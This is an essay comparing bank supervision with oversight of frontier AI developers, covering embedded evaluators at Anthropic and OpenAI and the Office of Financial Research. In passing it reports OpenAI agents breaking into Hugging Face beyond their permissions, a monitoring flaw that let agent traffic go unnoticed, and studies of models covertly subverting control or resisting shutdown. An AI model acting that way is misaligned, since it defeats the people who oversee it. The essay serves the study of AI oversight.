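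Classifying agents by what they have permission to do should last longer than classifying them by technical features, because making a payment is the same action whatever system does it. This classification would be less reliable at a frontier developer, because an agent's permissions are a good guide to its risk only if the agent stays within them, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did not. A developer's supervisor would still need to find out what a new model can do.

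Banks have complained about the uncertainty for years. In August 2024 the American Bankers Association (ABA) and 21 state associations asked regulators to clarify how model guidance applied to AI and who was responsible when a bank could not fully oversee a supplier's system (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, bankers associations offer recommendations for AI policy, risk management*, 2024). The ABA said again in October 2025 that the guidance predated the technology (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform*, 2025). After the April revision, another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objected that bankers would have to sort out many of the concerns about agentic AI themselves.

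The regulators answer that firm instructions would soon be wrong and might stop banks from adopting useful tools. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and writes mostly about what a bank "may" or "could" do, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) observes. Banks don't have to use the framework to assess themselves, and it creates no new expectations.

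Banks are partly responsible for this vagueness. In March 2026 two of their associations asked a federal standards body for voluntary, technology-neutral guidance on AI agents (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, BPI urge adoption of voluntary guidance for agentic AI use*, 2026). A bank can't easily learn from voluntary guidance exactly what will satisfy an examiner.

Examiners started asking new questions before the OCC wrote its framework. By June, AI was coming up in every bank examination, according to an unnamed source in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, examiners were also asking whether banks used Chinese-developed models and could trace their AI agents' decisions. Supervisors can evidently revise their questions within months, faster than they can issue formal guidance.

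It is less clear what examiners can do about a bad answer. Few generally accepted standards exist yet for AI agents, so under the OCC and FDIC rule of August 2026 an examiner may be able to offer only an informal observation. In October, Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the agencies to reverse their limits on examiners' powers, partly because she thought the limits left banks more exposed to cyberattacks. In late November, the FDIC was still asking the public how its technology examiners should distinguish unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments.

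## Permanent teams inside the supervised company

Examiners who work inside a company all year can notice a change or ask a new question without waiting for the next visit. The largest American banks already have resident examiners. In 2026 several writers proposed similar teams for frontier AI developers, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let in small groups of outsiders. These outsiders, usually called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access close to an employee's, but in most cases they can't give it orders.

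### What resident examiners do

In the Financial Times in September 2026, Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook and now a fellow at the Brookings Institution, described the work of resident bank examiners. They meet a bank's staff and managers, read its internal documents and follow its daily operations. They have to judge whether its leaders manage risk competently, not just check that the paperwork is complete.

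A resident examiner can hear about a new product while managers are still arguing over it, whereas a visiting examiner usually reads about it afterwards. This advantage is lost if residents don't act on what they hear. In the London Whale case, the OCC's residents at JPMorgan did not pursue the warnings they received.

Supervisors limit how long an examiner stays with one bank, so that the two do not grow too close. At the OCC the limit for a lead examiner is five years, according to Hughes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, reports that certain senior examiners must also wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. According to the same paper, the European Central Bank protects the secrets of the banks it inspects by having each bank give the inspectors a lockable office,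 their own workstations and read-only access to the relevant systems.

### Proposals for AI companies

In May 2026 two Wharton professors, probably Kevin Werbach and Peter Conti-Brown, called bank supervision the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI companies. They argued that banks are too complex to govern through legislation alone and change too much for a single approval to be enough, and that these AI companies need the same kind of oversight. Industry fees could fund a new supervisor. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily politics.

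*Experts Everywhere*, a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that quotes the professors to attack them, objects that examiners missed elementary mistakes at the banks that failed in 2023, and that a government with a poor record against Chinese espionage should not hold AI companies' secrets. The bank failures are a good reason not to rely only on having examiners on site. The worry about secrets is serious, but it may favour working on site. Charnock and colleagues point out that remote testing often means sending access credentials over the internet, where attackers can steal them. An evaluator who uses the company's computers in its own building takes much less information away.

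Hughes wants a new federal office to place a team in each frontier company, starting at the earliest stage of a model's design. He would rotate senior examiners every three years, because AI changes faster than banking. He also proposes stress tests, modelled on the Federal Reserve's annual tests of whether big banks could survive a severe recession. A company would face scenarios it had not seen, such as an AI system seizing control of a power grid or a payment network, and would have to show that its staff could override the system or shut it down. These drills would also measure how quickly a company can act on a problem, whereas most of the other proposals concentrate on finding problems.

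In the best-known pledge, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and cited the banking precedent (Amodei, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted governments to require the same of other companies, because outsiders would have to verify any agreement to slow AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

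Neither pledge settled the practical details, which Charnock and colleagues divide into seven questions. The table gives the main options and what they recommend.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what the agents can reach; whether models behave as their developers intend | All three, at a minimum |
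| How do they gather evidence? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
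| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

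The paper recommends continuous assessment because capabilities advance quickly. It accepts periodic reviews where continuous assessment isn't yet feasible. If the developer refuses a request for information, it should tell the evaluators why. The developer should also publish a plan for dealing with the evaluators' recommendations and report on its progress.

One option in the paper, a contract that lets a developer withdraw from an evaluation before the findings come out, would undermine the rest. It is meant to limit legal and reputational risk, and the legal risk is real. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and California sued OpenAI over its safety record in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a company could withdraw in exactly the cases where the public most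 needed to hear from the evaluators, whereas a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the results.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September. Their five conditions are:

- evaluators have no significant commercial ties to the company beyond the evaluation and keep editorial control;
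- each company hosts several evaluating organisations, which can say publicly where they disagree;
- evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without going through management;
- companies cannot retaliate against unflattering findings by suing the evaluators or cutting off their funds;
- evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

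Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit if companies adopted the letter's conditions. Even so, the conditions are a useful standard for judging the agreements companies have since made.

### The Frontier Act

All of these arrangements are voluntary so far. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require the largest AI companies to hire federally certified evaluators to review their safety continuously. OpenAI has endorsed parts of it. Congress had not passed the bill as of September, when Hughes described it.

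Hughes thinks the bill falls short of public supervision. Companies would hire their own evaluators, as securities issuers hired the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. The bill also wouldn't create an independent supervisor or put resident examiners inside the companies. Certification would keep out incompetent evaluators, but a company could still pick the most lenient of the competent ones.

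Some weaker requirements already exist. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories use qualified external evaluators. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

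### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

The first embedded assessments were short. Early in 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, both non-profits, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face and three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. During the monitoring test, someone accompanied their researchers on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose what OpenAI removed from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

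Anthropic's longer arrangement began in October. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction if it does not reveal the redacted text.

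Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with a colleague. The evaluators may not pass it on, even to other METR researchers who work with Anthropic. Anthropic withholds architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it says it will generally try to share them if the stakes are high enough.

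METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. Anthropic has created three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

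OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the announcement:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will send six people for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
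- **Transluce**, a research organisation, will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether its trained models behave as intended.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's role looks closer to consulting than to supervision, as Mowshowitz observes. If OpenAI pays for the work, the arrangement may also conflict with the forum's condition on commercial ties. But Goodfire is apparently not for sale. Mowshowitz cites a report that it turned down an offer of more than $5 billion from OpenAI.

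### Apollo's four claims

Apollo will organise its assessment around specific claims, which it will try to support or refute:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
2. Demanding tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it while doing work inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about doing it, that reasoning would be detectable.

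This resembles a safety case, which is a developer's structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI says the assessments will complement its own safety cases. Assessing specific claims has an advantage over a general inspection because readers can see exactly what Apollo concluded and where it lacked evidence. An evaluator could also test the same four claims on each new model, making it easier to see whether newer models were doing worse.

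The evidence would not carry over as easily as the claims, because a new training run might create new incentives. A model that has behaved well at work for four months might stop doing so after an update. The claims also cover only one kind of danger, and a team that spent all its time on subversion could overlook an unrelated problem elsewhere in the company.

OpenAI limits Apollo to information relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It can withhold material because of security, technical difficulty or trade secrets, but not merely because it looks bad. Apollo wants more access, arguing that a fully independent assessment requires the same access as an employee, with all the relevant data and logs, even if the developer is trying to hide something (TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori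 di Apollo Research*). For example, an evaluator may need training data to find out whether a developer trained a model specifically to pass a test for shutdown resistance.

Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on conversations with employees. Apollo can interview only people whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can't publish anything based on what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can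 establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

Tomek Korbak, one of the safety employees OpenAI fired in October, had been its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wants to abandon. OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects these relationships to deepen. The agreements do not deliver what Altman promised in September, although OpenAI started voluntarily and the relationships may deepen. The limits on conversation are probably the most damaging, because employees can tell an outsider what she has failed to ask about, and they are less likely to do so if their employer must be included.

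### How much delay a permanent team removes

The argument for permanent teams is that if a company changes too much between visits, its examiners should stay on site permanently. But supervisory lag has four parts, and having examiners on site helps with some of them much more than others.

A permanent team helps most with detection. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is good evidence for this, although the study was separate from the work of the team of six. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Scores from unreleased models made that much harder to argue. METR obtained those scores, and interviews with researchers, because Anthropic gave it access. A permanent team could have followed the trend as it developed,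 without first having to negotiate access.

A small team can still miss a great deal. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team at Anthropic to use most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents. Six is not a tiny number relative to Anthropic's staff, given that JPMorgan had about 65 resident examiners for more than 200,000 employees. But AI agents do much of Anthropic's work, and they produce far more material than the same number of people would. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. Charnock and colleagues report that the visit grew from two planned days to six, and that the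 AI used to help read the material cost about $400,000 and was often unreliable.

Working inside the company also helps supervisors understand its systems, though less dependably. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring, it found that changing one software setting made the company's systems misidentify the source of an agent's traffic, so the monitors would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An evaluator on site can also ask the engineers who built a dataset what is missing from it, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

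Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Even if the gap closed completely, evaluators would be no better informed than the company, and OpenAI's own engineers were slow to understand the early signs of the Hugging Face attack. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude from this that companies should record how long they take to get from a warning sign to an adequate assessment. An embedded team would be well placed to keep that record.

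### Evaluators and supervisors

A team with no authority cannot shorten the time it takes to decide and act, except by persuading someone who has it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore distinguish an evaluator from a supervisor. They say a bank supervisor has three things that Amodei's plan leaves out:

- **Independent pay.** The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who disagrees with it.
- **A ladder of responses.** The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows what comes next.
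- **Power to act.** The supervisor can, for example, freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise capital.

They argue that an evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has none of these and is really an auditor. They would create an independent supervisor by contract, paid from a common fund to which all the participating companies contribute. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. Someone who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

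Banking offers a precedent for supervision by contract. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. Legislation came later. Rosenbacke and colleagues think AI supervision would also need legislation to last. This seems right, since a company could decline to renew a contract just when the supervisor became inconvenient.

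The earlier example of a six-month response can show how much authority might help. Suppose the supervisor spends two of those months on understanding and four on deciding and acting, and the AI time horizon again doubles every four months. The figures for the time each arrangement saves are invented, so only the comparison between arrangements matters.

| Arrangement | Detect | Understand | Decide and act | Total | Growth in the horizon |
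|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual visits (worst case) | 12 months | 2 months | 4 months | 18 months | 23-fold |
| Permanent team without authority | Almost none | 1 month | 4 months | 5 months | 2.4-fold |
| Permanent team that can give orders | Almost none | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 1.4-fold |

Replacing annual visits with a permanent team removes most of the delay. Nearly all of the remaining delay is time spent deciding and acting, which more access will not reduce.

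Publication can put pressure on a company, but it also adds delay. An evaluator who reports quarterly may find a problem just after one report, then wait three months for the next and longer while the company reviews it for redactions. The horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 in those three months. This delay is why it matters that evaluators can go straight to the board, as the AI Evaluator Forum proposes, and why Charnock and colleagues want a government body to hear about serious concerns that a company has not resolved.

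The findings from METR's work at Anthropic, published on 5 November, show how little an evaluator can do with an alarming result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She could say so in public, but only Anthropic could decide whether she was right and how to respond. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

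McCandlish also admitted that Anthropic had redacted "a lot", which made METR's work harder to check. He said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. The second reason is respectable, because faster competitors would increase the danger METR was describing. But an evaluator that depends on public pressure needs the public to see the evidence, whereas a government supervisor could have read it confidentially and acted on it.

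Authority does not guarantee action either. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank that collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The Swiss supervisor had raised concerns for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The power to stop a training run at an AI company could also go unused, particularly if stopping would cost the company a great deal and the evidence was uncertain.

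Evaluators who can't give orders may also learn more. Engineers may talk more freely to someone who can't halt their project, and a company may show more to evaluators it has invited in than to an enforcer. A supervisor with legal rights of access would depend less on this goodwill, but even bank examiners need people to volunteer information the examiners didn't know to ask for. One solution is for embedded evaluators to investigate and report their findings to a public authority that can issue orders. The authority would need enough expertise to decide quickly, or it would add another delay.

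### Capture through closeness

People who share an office for years tend to see things the same way. Critics of resident examiners call the result capture, meaning that supervisors come to serve the firm's interests. An examiner may start to trust people she likes and stop asking questions that would embarrass them.

In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its supervisors had missed the dangers behind the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that they deferred too much to the banks. One told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. If capture can set in that fast, rotating examiners every three or five years will not prevent it.

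But Beim also found that staff within the New York Fed were afraid to contradict their superiors, and that the search for consensus weakened their conclusions. Moving examiners out of the banks would not have solved these problems. He recommended hiring people who were willing to speak up and encouraging them to do it. His report is therefore evidence that resident examiners can be captured, but not that visiting examiners would have done better.

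Several of the AI proposals offer partial answers. Hosting more than one evaluating organisation, as the forum recommends, makes it harder for a company to win over every evaluator, and each organisation can catch problems the others miss. Publishing detailed reports lets outsiders notice when an evaluator has become too lenient, at least if the redactions are light. Waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with the developer reduce the temptation to please a future employer. Charnock and colleagues would also apply them to jobs with the developer's competitors, because an evaluator could take valuable secrets there.

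Rotating examiners between companies is more awkward in AI than in banking. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators because they may also work for other developers. If examiners moved from one frontier company to the next every three years, as Hughes proposes, each company would have a stronger reason to hide its most important methods from them. Using government examiners with a legal duty of confidentiality would reduce the problem, though companies might still worry about what examiners would remember when they moved on to a competitor.

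METR's conduct so far offers some reassurance. In the month that Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever, METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. A captured evaluator might have waited until after the sale. But Anthropic's leaders had already said that AI was speeding up their research, so METR was not contradicting the company. A better test would be whether METR published a finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety commitments and denied it.

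Closeness between evaluators and company staff is probably a smaller danger at present than the way companies select their evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who comes in, what they can see and whether to invite them back. An organisation four months into a pilot, hoping for broader access in the next phase, has a reason to be agreeable even before its staff make friends at the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. Banks pay for much of their supervision through compulsory fees, but they cannot dismiss an examiner or choose a more accommodating one.

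## A research office inside the regulator: the Office of Financial Research

A team inside one company can't see what is happening at the others, so it can't detect dangers that become visible only when someone combines figures from many firms. Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR) in 2010 to combine such figures for American finance. The OFR collects data, studies threats to the financial system and reports to the agencies that supervise banks and markets. It does not examine firms and can't order them to change anything. Several governments have since created research bodies for AI, most of which have even less power over companies.

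### Why Congress created it

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (a private investment fund that often borrows heavily), failed in 1998. It had borrowed and lent through 75 firms, many of which reportedly did not know how large its total debts were, according to the OFR's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024). Each firm and its supervisor could know everything about that firm's dealings with the fund, while nobody knew the fund's total debts.

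The same problem reappeared on a larger scale in the 2007–2008 crisis. At a conference in February 2009, a group of specialists in bank statistics decided that regulators had lacked the data to anticipate the crisis and needed a powerful research body, according to Carrier Management (2013). Senators Jack Reed and Mark Warner took up the idea. Timothy Geithner, then Treasury secretary, strongly opposed an independent body, according to the campaign group Better Markets. Congress created the office anyway but put it inside the Treasury.

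### What the law lets it do

The OFR's powers come from sections 151 to 156 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crisis. The president appoints its director for six years with the Senate's consent. The director testifies to Congress every year, and no other official may demand to review the testimony first. The OFR works for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of the heads of the financial regulators, chaired by the Treasury secretary.

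The office has two statutory centres. The Data Center can require reports from any financial company to judge whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens financial stability. If a company refuses, the director can issue a subpoena that a court will enforce. The director must first find in writing that the office needs the data, and must coordinate with the company's regulator. The Research and Analysis Center measures risk across the whole system, evaluates stress tests, investigates market failures and keeps experts for other regulators to consult.

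The OFR can write binding rules only about collecting and standardising data. If the regulators on the Council fail to apply the office's standards within three years, the office may apply them itself. Bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets, and any other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises, pay fees that fund the office (U.S. Code). The director sets the budget and the number of staff, but must consult the Treasury secretary about both.

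### Ten years to fill one gap

A repo, or repurchase agreement, is in effect a short-term loan in which the borrower sells a security for cash and promises to buy it back. In most of the American market, a clearing house guarantees the trade or a custodian bank holds the security. In uncleared bilateral repo, the two firms deal directly with each other. Regulators had no regular record of these trades, although hedge funds relied on them heavily.

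| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Early 2015 | Nine firms volunteer data on their bilateral repo for three days |
| 2016 | The Council asks the OFR for a permanent repo collection |
| 2019 | The OFR adopts a rule for cleared repo, but not for the uncleared bilateral kind |
| September 2019 and March 2020 | Repo markets come under stress, and regulators can't see much of the trading |
| June 2022 | Nine dealers volunteer three days of data on uncleared bilateral repo |
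| January 2023 | The OFR proposes to make reporting compulsory |
| May 2024 | The OFR adopts the final rule |
| December 2024 | Securities dealers start to report daily |
| July 2025 | Other large firms join them, completing the collection |

In the first pilot, the OFR collected market data directly from the industry for the first time. The nine firms covered about half the bilateral market, but they used their own reporting systems with no common standard. The OFR's *Lessons from the Bilateral Repo Data Collection Pilot* (2016) warned that this may have lowered data quality and called for a permanent collection.

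That took more than ten years from the first pilot, and about nine from the Council's request. Most of the delay came before the OFR proposed to make reporting compulsory. The technical work was apparently not the main obstacle, since the first daily reports arrived only seven months after the final rule. The OFR had also lost half its staff by 2020, which probably added to the delay.

The last delays were smaller. The OFR gave the second group of firms three more months, then granted some of them a limited waiver three days before the deadline, according to the timeline in the OFR's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*.

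Even the OFR's quickest stretch, the 23 months from its proposal to the first compulsory reports, would be slow for AI. If the AI time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 54-fold in that time.

In December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told members of clearing houses to clear their repo trades in Treasury securities. The OFR expected this to shrink the uncleared segment of the repo market, which it was still preparing to measure. Mandatory clearing is now due in 2027, so the office will have at least some data from before the change.

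### What the data showed

The American repo market averaged about $12.6 trillion a day in the third quarter of 2025, of which $5.0 trillion was uncleared and bilateral, according to the OFR's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025). In 2022 the OFR had estimated the uncleared bilateral segment at just over $2 trillion. The trade publication Risk.net ran the headline *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected* (NCCBR means uncleared bilateral repo). The headline probably overstates the surprise. Much of what the second group of firms reported was in foreign currencies, so the two figures may not cover the same trades. The OFR's total for the whole market was also only about $700 billion above earlier estimates.

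The data on "haircuts" were more revealing. A haircut is the amount by which the collateral exceeds the loan, as a share of the collateral's value. If lenders demand a haircut of h, a fund can hold securities worth up to

1/h

times its own money. With a 2% haircut it can hold 50 times its own money. With a zero haircut, the formula sets no limit at all.

The 2022 pilot found zero haircuts on 70% of uncleared bilateral repo, a widely cited figure. The OFR's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025) reports a share of 56% in the compulsory data for early 2025. About half of the zero-haircut trades were between companies in the same group, which the pilot could not fully identify. Excluding trades within groups lowered the share to 42%. Some of the drop since the pilot could be a real change over three years, but the trades within groups show that the pilot was misleading.

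Among hedge funds, however, the share was still 65%. A dealer often borrows from a fund and lends to it at the same time, so the two loans largely cancel out and the practice is less reckless than it looks. The dealer can still lose money if the fund defaults and the prices of the two securities have moved apart. *OFR’s Pilot Provides Unique Window Into the Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Market* (2022) described this risk and said more work was needed to judge it.

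With the full data, the OFR could finally show who was lending to whom. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) calculated that in the second half of 2025, hedge funds borrowed about $1.8 trillion more through repo than they lent. It also found that banks were borrowing from money market funds and lending to hedge funds, a newer role for banks that might affect financial stability. An examiner at one bank could see that bank's part in this but not how large the whole pattern was.

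### A common name for every firm

To add up a fund's debts, a regulator has to know which records at different banks refer to that fund. The OFR's other notable product is the legal entity identifier, a unique code for each party to financial transactions, which it helped develop with international bodies. American regulators first required the code in 2012. By 2025, issuers around the world had assigned almost 3.1 million codes.

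The OFR could promote the legal entity identifier (LEI), but it needed other regulators to require it. When about 500,000 firms had an LEI, the office said American regulators were holding back wider adoption, according to A-Team Insight's *OFR says 500,000 LEIs are Not Enough to Achieve Expected Benefits*. The OFR also counts how often financial data standards appear in new rules. Its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for 2027 gives seven cases for 2024 and none for 2025, a drop the office attributes to the administration's deregulation.

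### Warnings and what came of them

The OFR also has to report threats to Congress each year. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* highlights rapidly rising hedge-fund borrowing, technology suppliers through which a cyberattack could spread, and very optimistic prices for shares and corporate debt. Warnings this broad are hard to judge for accuracy because almost any crisis would confirm one of them. The hedge-fund warning is more useful than the others because the OFR can now attach numbers to it.

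The OFR's clearest failure came in March 2020, when the authorities could not say who was selling billions of dollars' worth of Treasury securities or who had borrowed too much through repo, according to Brookings' *Fixing financial data to assess systemic risk*. Congress had created the office ten years earlier to answer this kind of question.

In *A Government Agency Worth Saving* (2025), Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, and the economist Lawrence Goodman wrote that the office "has not measured up to its original purpose" but that Congress should restructure it rather than close it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2014 that the Council still had no comprehensive way to identify new threats. It also found that one of the two OFR data tools it reviewed did not focus on risks to the financial system and the other was still a prototype. American Banker reported that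 another GAO review found the OFR and the Federal Reserve were missing chances to pool their monitoring.

The Council has rarely used its stronger powers. It has placed four financial companies that aren't banks under the Federal Reserve's supervision, but had released them all by 2018 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). It has formally recommended tougher standards for a financial activity only once, in 2012, and regulators don't have to follow such recommendations, according to a 2023 review by GAO. Council staff told GAO that recommendations in the Council's annual reports could deal with most risks.

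This doesn't show that the Council ignored the OFR, which may have agreed that stronger measures were unnecessary. The OFR's performance measures can't settle the question either. They show that it answered all of the Council's research requests on time every year from 2021 to 2025, but they don't track whether anyone acted differently as a result.

### An office that others can shrink

The OFR has lost much of its staff twice. The figures for 2016 and 2020 come from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and the rest come from the OFR's budget document. The later staff figures are full-time equivalents for the fiscal year.

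| Year | Staff | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2016 | 214 | |
| September 2020 | 107 | |
| 2021 | 111 | $70.5 million |
| 2024 | 162 | $119.1 million |
| 2025 | 189 | $100.5 million |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | $85.5 million |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | $62.0 million |

The first director left at the end of 2017, and a Treasury official took over as acting director. The office laid off 40 people in August 2018, according to Competition Policy International, citing Reuters. The administration was also revising the office's mission to limit its independence, according to Brookings' *Don’t dismantle the post-crisis early warning system*.

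In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to all but abolish the OFR, arguing that it duplicated other agencies' work and that the Council could do its own research. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not go into the bill they had chosen. By March 2026 the office had about 100 employees and was preparing more layoffs to reach a target of 70 (Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026)). The Treasury says the aim is efficiency. Large financial firms fund the OFR, so the cuts save them money but don't reduce the federal deficit.

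The director's fixed term and the industry fees protected the OFR less than they seemed to. The layoffs happened because the Treasury decided to shrink the office's budget. An AI research office funded by industry fees would be just as vulnerable if a minister could cut its spending.

The OFR completed its repo collection while it was losing nearly half its workforce. Once a rule requires firms to report, data can keep arriving after many of the analysts have gone. But the Data Center is due to shrink from 29 people to 10, and those 10 will have to check the quality of reports covering trillions of dollars in transactions. The office has also closed a computing platform it built for all the Council's agencies to share.

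In *Resurrecting the OFR* (2022), the law professor Hilary Allen saw the first round of cuts as a chance to rebuild. She argued that financial regulators need more than economists, lawyers and accountants to deal with new sources of risk such as financial technology. A rebuilt office would still have needed protection from the next administration.

### The research bodies that AI already has

Few people seem to have proposed the OFR as a model for AI. Hughes, the Wharton professors, and Rosenbacke and colleagues all start with the bank supervisor as their model. But three existing public bodies do some of what the OFR does.

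The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, sometimes before release, and publishes research on their dangers. In 2023 the British government gave the institute's predecessor an initial £100 million, roughly twice what the OFR expects to spend in 2027, though the money was for more than one year. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department. It tests models and develops guidelines. Both organizations have depended on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

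The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has the power under the EU's AI Act to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model.

| | OFR | UK institute and CAISI | European AI Office and panel |
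|---|---|---|---|
| Own research or expert advice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can compel companies to supply information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regular measurements from all companies in one format | Yes, for repo | No | Partly |
| Can order a company to act | No | No | Yes |

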